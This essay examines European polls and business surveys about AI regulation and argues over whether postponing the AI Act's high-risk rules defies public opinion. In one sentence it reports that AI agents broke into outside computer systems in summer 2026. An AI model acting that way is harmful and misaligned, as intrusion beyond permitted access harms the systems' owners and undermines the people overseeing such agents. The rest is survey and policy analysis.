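People can choose regulation in a survey without having thought much about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling company Mandate. When asked about AI's merits, 45% of respondents in both Hungary and Italy were neutral or answered "don't know", as were 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. Dessewffy concludes that much of continental Europe is undecided about AI.

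Treating neutral respondents as unsure may overstate the uncertainty, because someone who thinks that AI helps doctors and harms schools might reasonably give a neutral answer. When YouGov asked Germans how they felt about AI, the neutral and undecided also came to 41%, but 38% were neutral and only 3% answered "don't know".

People can also be unsure about AI but still want it regulated. Only 22% of Germans were undecided on YouGov's regulation question, so at least 19% were neutral or unsure about AI but still took a position on regulation. Uncertainty might be a reason to want regulation. In the conjoint experiment, people who found AI's consequences unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety.

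This preference was also stronger among those who saw AI as risky, while left-right ideology made little difference. Opinion could therefore shift as people's view of the risks changes. All three late-2025 surveys came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and support for safety may have grown since.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, seven of them in the EU, with fieldwork that began in 2024. Respondents considered scenarios in which AI had different effects on employment and said how strictly governments should regulate AI in the workplace. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right,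 but both groups' answers varied with the scenario.

Support for some kind of oversight was broader. In all eleven countries, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support in Italy was among the lowest, at around 60%. People may be fairly settled on wanting a regulator but more flexible about how strict it should be.

This flexibility gives some support to those who want to delay rules for the sake of competitiveness, since voters who expect AI to create jobs may tolerate lighter regulation. But the scenarios varied AI's effect on employment, not the effect of regulation, which the case for delay depends on. To test that effect, a pollster would have to tell people that applying the rules on schedule would lead to job losses in Europe, and the size of those losses would be disputed.

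## How campaigners, industry and the Commission used survey results

Campaigners cited polls about the AI Act before it became law. In November 2023, talks between Parliament and the member states on the final text stalled after France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Euronews (2023) reported the deadlock alongside a new poll in which more than two thirds of respondents wanted the EU to regulate these models.

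### ControlAI's poll during the 2023 negotiations

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on powerful AI, had commissioned the poll from YouGov. YouGov conducted it online between 21 and 28 November, surveying 1,095 adults in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,110 in Spain and 1,052 in Italy. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) summarises the questions rather than quoting them. The table compares the main results with the final Act.

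| Proposal | Support | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Creators of models are wholly or partly responsible for harm | Over 80% in all four countries | Fines for breaking the Act, but no rules on compensating victims |
| Creators must prove that their models are safe | Over two thirds in all four, 78% in Spain | Makers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks, but need no approval before release |
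| Companies must register training runs for powerful models | From 63% in France to 68% in Germany | Makers must notify the Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power |
| Governments can disable dangerous AI systems | Over two thirds in all four, 76% in Spain | The Commission can require a maker to withdraw a model |

ControlAI used the results against the French and German governments. It accused French politicians and AI companies of wanting the Act to cover only the products built on foundation models. It pointed out that no more than 6% in any country wanted to hold only the distributors of models responsible for harm. It also contrasted French public opinion with lobbying by Mistral, a French AI company that wanted an exemption. In France, 70% did not trust technology bosses to act in the public interest on AI, while 19% did.

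The poll is good evidence that few people thought developers should bear no responsibility. But France and Germany worried that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral, and none of the questions in ControlAI's summary mentions that risk. The 80% is also a broad category, because "wholly or partially" responsible includes people who would put most of the blame on someone else. A respondent could want courts to hold developers liable for harm and still oppose safety rules that apply before a model goes on sale.

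Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, ten days after the fieldwork ended, and it included binding rules for general-purpose models. The timing doesn't show that the poll influenced them, because Parliament had been asking for such rules since June and, according to Euronews, the negotiators had seemed close to a consensus at the end of October, before the poll took place.

### Polls on enforcing the EU's digital laws

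In 2025, campaigners turned to whether the EU would enforce its existing technology laws under American pressure. People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025) reports a YouGov poll that the group commissioned with WeMove Europe, another campaign group. YouGov surveyed 2,070 people in France, 2,323 in Germany and 2,077 in Spain that June. About two thirds wanted Europe to enforce its laws on Big Tech even if this damaged relations with Donald Trump, while 13–14% took the opposite view. Support was 74% among voters of Germany's CDU/CSU, the party of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and campaigners told her that her own base wanted her to stay firm.

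Corlin's *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech* gives much higher shares of people who thought enforcement was too relaxed than this poll's press release does.

| "Too relaxed" | France | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vs Big Tech | 42% | 47% | 38% |
| Corlin | 63% | 59% | 49% |

Neither publication explains the gap, but the two sets of figures would be consistent if Corlin's leave out people who answered "don't know". With 20% undecided in Germany, 47% of all respondents would be 59% of those with an opinion. The same explanation would require about a third of French respondents to be undecided. Corlin writes that a majority in each country wanted stricter enforcement, but the press release's figures show no majority in any country, and Corlin's own figures put Spain just short of one.

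People vs Big Tech's *Nearly Half of Europeans Want X Banned* reports a second YouGov poll, from January 2026, after the Commission had fined the social network X €120 million. Across five countries, 47% wanted the EU to ban X if it failed to fix its breaches of EU law. YouGov's tables also contain a forced-choice question about the EU's online safety and privacy laws:

| More important that the EU... | France | Germany | Spain | Italy | Poland |
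|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| protects online safety and privacy, even if this damages the relationship with the USA | 73% | 70% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| has a good relationship with the USA, even if this means relaxing these laws | 13% | 16% | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Don't know | 14% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 17% |

This question is better balanced than most in the debate because both options come with a benefit and a specific drawback. But the drawback of protection is diplomatic tension, rather than slower AI development or weaker European companies. The two polls also focus largely on American companies, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to European ones too. Someone could therefore want the EU to punish X and still think a small Belgian maker of hiring software needs more time to comply.

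People vs Big Tech also opposed the AI omnibus. In June 2026 it joined a protest outside the Commission, and its director, Ava Lee, told The Brussels Times that weakening laws such as the AI Act would undermine Europe's control over its digital future. The group's polls suggest people would support a firm stance against the US government, but they didn't cover the high-risk rules.

### The Amsterdam researchers' "mismatch"

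In the University of Amsterdam interview *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation*, researcher Sophie Morosoli says that citizens generally do not favour deregulation and that some governments' decisions clash with what people want. Her claim is based on an online survey of 6,961 people in April 2025, which she and her colleagues describe in AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025). The survey covered Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, of which only Denmark and the Netherlands are in the EU.

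Respondents chose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, and human rights came first in every country. They also tended to reject letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions. The researchers cite, as evidence of what governments were doing, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, which mentions innovation 62 times in 25 pages, and the Commission's decision to drop a separate law on liability for harm from AI.

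The results do not show that public opinion conflicts with the omnibus, which the Commission proposed seven months after the survey. People who reject unrestricted AI development could still accept a later start for some rules, because the AI Act restricts companies with or without the omnibus.

A more relevant result is that respondents wanted governments to regulate only high-risk AI. The regulation-first side can argue that the omnibus postponed the rules people care about most. Supporters of lighter rules can reply that the same people would leave most AI unregulated. AlgoSoc also reports that many respondents were ambivalent about how to regulate AI, a qualification missing from Morosoli's interview.

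### What firms reported about costs and delays

Supporters of delay or lighter rules have relied heavily on business surveys, in which firms report their own costs and plans. *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, an October 2025 press release from the trade group ACT | The App Association, announced one of the most prominent of these surveys. Of the EU and UK firms surveyed, 60% reported delayed access to frontier models (the most advanced AI models), and 58% of developers said regulation had delayed their own launches. According to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), ACT's president, Morgan Reed, used the announcement to call for a "pause" that would leave privacy protections intact.

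The polling company TechnoMetrica surveyed more than 1,000 small technology firms online, but some were American, and the summary by ACT | The App Association doesn't give the number in the EU. The summary also combines EU firms with British ones, to which the AI Act applies only if they do business in the EU. In its full report, ACT blames the AI Act along with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest platforms) and two British laws. One ACT member complains in the report that Apple's AI features arrived late, a delay that Meta (2026) attributes to the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act.

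The high-risk rules were not due to start until August 2026, so they could have delayed launches in 2025 only by making firms prepare early. Regulation also slows American firms, where 44% of developers reported launch delays. The 14-point difference between Europe and America is a better, though still rough, measure of what European rules add. Jones notes that 60% of the European developers had not removed or downgraded any features to comply.

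ACT also estimated that delays cost the average EU or UK firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this, $78,000 to $313,000, is money that firms would have saved if new AI models had reached them three to twelve months earlier. ACT did not ask firms for this figure. It took median operating costs of $1.75 million and multiplied them by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share facing delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (50%) and the share of losses that firms can't work around (70%). For a delay of a full year:

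$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

The calculation leaves out how much AI saves. According to ACT, the median saving is 8.9% of costs, or about $156,000 a year for such a firm, so the estimated loss is twice what the firm saves from AI. Including the 8.9% reduces the estimated loss from a one-year delay to about $28,000, and ACT's overall range to roughly $38,000–$90,000. Most of the remaining loss is lost revenue, which ACT estimated by assuming that firms that lose clients lose 5–10% of their income.

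Meta repeated ACT's findings in its March 2026 submission to the Commission's fitness check of digital rules, putting the annual cost per business at €94,000 to €455,000. ACT's ranges were €94,000 to €322,000 for all firms and €160,000 to €453,000 for those directly affected, so Meta seems to have combined the bottom of one range with the top of the other.

CCIA Europe's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) presents a smaller survey of 155 founders and senior managers, conducted between February and June 2026. The Dutch organisation DutchBasecamp ran the survey independently and launched it in partnership with CCIA Europe, a technology industry association. Over the previous year, 58% of respondents had delayed entering another EU market and 45% had paused or cancelled features. DutchBasecamp recruited them through its own network, partner organisations and open participation,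 which may have attracted people with complaints. CCIA Europe says the results are not an estimate for all EU start-ups, but this caveat appears in the notes at the end, while the 79% is in the headline.

These founders' complaints don't clearly support delaying the AI Act either. More than half of the founders had avoided an EU country because of regulatory concerns, which CCIA Europe links to differences in how national authorities interpret and enforce the rules. A delay would not remove those differences. The study's lead author, Masha Moisseyeva, said that founders wanted clear, workable rules and were "not asking the EU to lower its standards".

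*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports telephone interviews in summer 2025 with 604 firms that had at least 20 employees. Of these firms, 56% agreed that the AI Act brings German companies more drawbacks than benefits. Asked what held back their use of AI, 53% named legal hurdles or uncertainty, but just as many named a lack of technical know-how. In another Bitkom survey, 48% of firms blamed excessive regulation for Europe's lack of products like ChatGPT, while 73% thought clear AI rules could give European companies an advantage. Firms that see an advantage in clear rules might prefer finished standards and guidance to a weaker law.

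### Industry's polls of the public

There are few clear examples of delay advocates citing polls of citizens. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) repeats the association's argument that preparations are unfinished, and cites no poll. The argument doesn't need one, because whether the standards are ready doesn't depend on public opinion. The opening chapters of Meta's document cite several business surveys and a survey of 5,000 EU consumers about the effects of the Digital Markets Act, but no poll on AI rules. Meta also cites "Stop the Clock", an open letter to the Commission from more than 60 companies, including Airbus and ASML, but the letter is evidence only of what large companies want.

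The clearest exception is Bitkom's *KI-Nutzung boomt* (2025), a press release about a telephone survey of 1,005 people in Germany in March and April 2025. It reports that 56% wanted AI regulation loosened to make Germany more competitive. In the same release, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called for an innovation-friendly approach to the AI Act and more freedom for companies.

The statement in the survey was "Damit Deutschland wettbewerbsfähig wird, sollte die Regulierung von KI gelockert werden" ("For Germany to become competitive, the regulation of AI should be loosened"). It assumes that loosening the rules would work and mentions no loss of protection. Asking whether AI should respect "our rights and values" is one-sided in the opposite direction. The same respondents' most common worry, at 52%, was that AI had too few rules and controls.

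Half a year later, 59% of Germans in YouGov's forced-choice poll put effective regulation ahead of free AI development. If opinion did not change in between, at least 15% must have agreed with both statements (56 + 59 − 100). They may have wanted lighter but still effective rules, or simply agreed with whichever goal the pollster presented. The 56% is evidence of sympathy for looser rules in general, but neither question was about postponing rules.

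In another industry poll, YouGov surveyed 5,355 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain in April 2026 for the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include large American companies. According to BSA (2026), 60% thought Europeans should be able to choose technology providers from anywhere in the world, and 25% thought they should be limited to providers headquartered in the EU. BSA cited these results in its campaign against policies that favour European suppliers.

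YouGov's tables show that the question began "Assuming that all tech providers follow EU rules". The answers therefore don't support loosening the rules. The alternative was also extreme, because it would have banned every foreign provider. In another YouGov poll, almost two thirds said that replacing American technology services with European ones was a good idea (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). People can like that idea and still want to keep the option of buying American.

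BSA also stressed that only 8% of respondents put the location of a provider's headquarters among their top two criteria. In Germany the figure was 14%, but in Bitkom's survey 48% of Germans called the provider's country of origin decisive when choosing an AI tool. BSA's respondents could pick only two criteria and were thinking of services such as email and cloud storage, while Bitkom's could pick any number. Each association can therefore cite a real figure to support its position on European technology.

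### The Commission's reply in June 2026

When The Brussels Times asked about the 2026 Eurobarometer, in which 80% chose careful regulation, a Commission spokesperson said the EU was listening to citizens' concerns. The spokesperson said the omnibus made the rules simpler and friendlier to innovation, set a clear timetable for high-risk systems, and strengthened protection by banning "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The Commission took a similar line in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), its written response to the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups. The response describes the omnibus's aim as cutting administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights.

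The omnibus adds protection against some AI systems and delays it for others. Its ban protects people from sexual deepfakes but does nothing for a job applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects before December 2027. The clear timetable addresses that concern only for people who accept the readiness argument, and the Eurobarometer included no question about readiness.

### Does delay defy the public?

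The regulation-first side's argument from public opinion is that most people want regulation, so delay defies the public. It needs four premises:

1. Most Europeans want AI regulated.
2. They want the particular rules that the omnibus postponed.
3. Postponing these rules denies people what they want.
4. Nothing else that the public wants justifies the postponement.

Polls strongly support the claim that Europeans want AI regulated. Besides the 80% in the Eurobarometer, Pereira and Yilmaz reported that majorities in all seven countries of YouGov's 2025 poll put effective regulation first. Bitkom's poll doesn't contradict this, because the 56% who favoured loosening regulation may still want some.

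The second is plausible. Large majorities want careful management of AI at work, and AlgoSoc's respondents wanted rules for high-risk systems. But people who want some protection from unfair hiring software may not want all the documentation and checks that the Act requires, and pollsters have hardly asked about these requirements.

Defenders of the omnibus dispute the third premise because the rules have been postponed, not repealed. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the text that members adopted, amends the AI Act but leaves it in force, and the high-risk rules now have fixed starting dates. Someone who wants these rules could be content to get them in December 2027. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that some of the Act's most important safeguards had not yet started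 to apply, and that the changes go far beyond technical ones.

EDRi is right that the omnibus does more than change dates. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance no longer count automatically as high-risk. Systems sold before the new start dates may also be permanently exempt if they aren't changed. Postponement differs little from repeal for these products, but the defenders' reply holds for hiring software that first goes on sale in 2028, provided the EU doesn't postpone the rules again.

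Polls support the usual reply to the fourth premise, that the public also wants strong European firms. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 74% wanted the EU to support European-owned AI tools. AIDAQ's *Large majority wants digital technology, software and services from Europe* summarises a Bitkom survey in which 79% wanted Germany to invest more in key digital technologies. These results justify delay only if delay helps European firms and people would accept weaker protection in return.

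Both conditions are doubtful. The omnibus gives American companies that sell in Europe the same extra time as their European competitors, and The Brussels Times reports that campaigners expect Big Tech to benefit most. Small European firms might gain more in relative terms, because they have fewer staff to handle compliance. As for the trade-off, YouGov's respondents mostly chose regulation even if it slowed AI development, though YouGov didn't tell them that European firms might fall behind. Governments can also invest in European AI, as people in Bitkom's survey wanted, without postponing rules.

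Even if all four premises were true, they would not by themselves show that lawmakers should follow the polls. Citizens rarely know how far the standards have progressed, while members of Parliament can ask the people writing them. Morosoli suggests citizens' assemblies, public consultations and reserved seats for citizens on advisory bodies. In an assembly, participants could hear from a standards body, a software company and a rejected job applicant before deciding whether the rules should wait.
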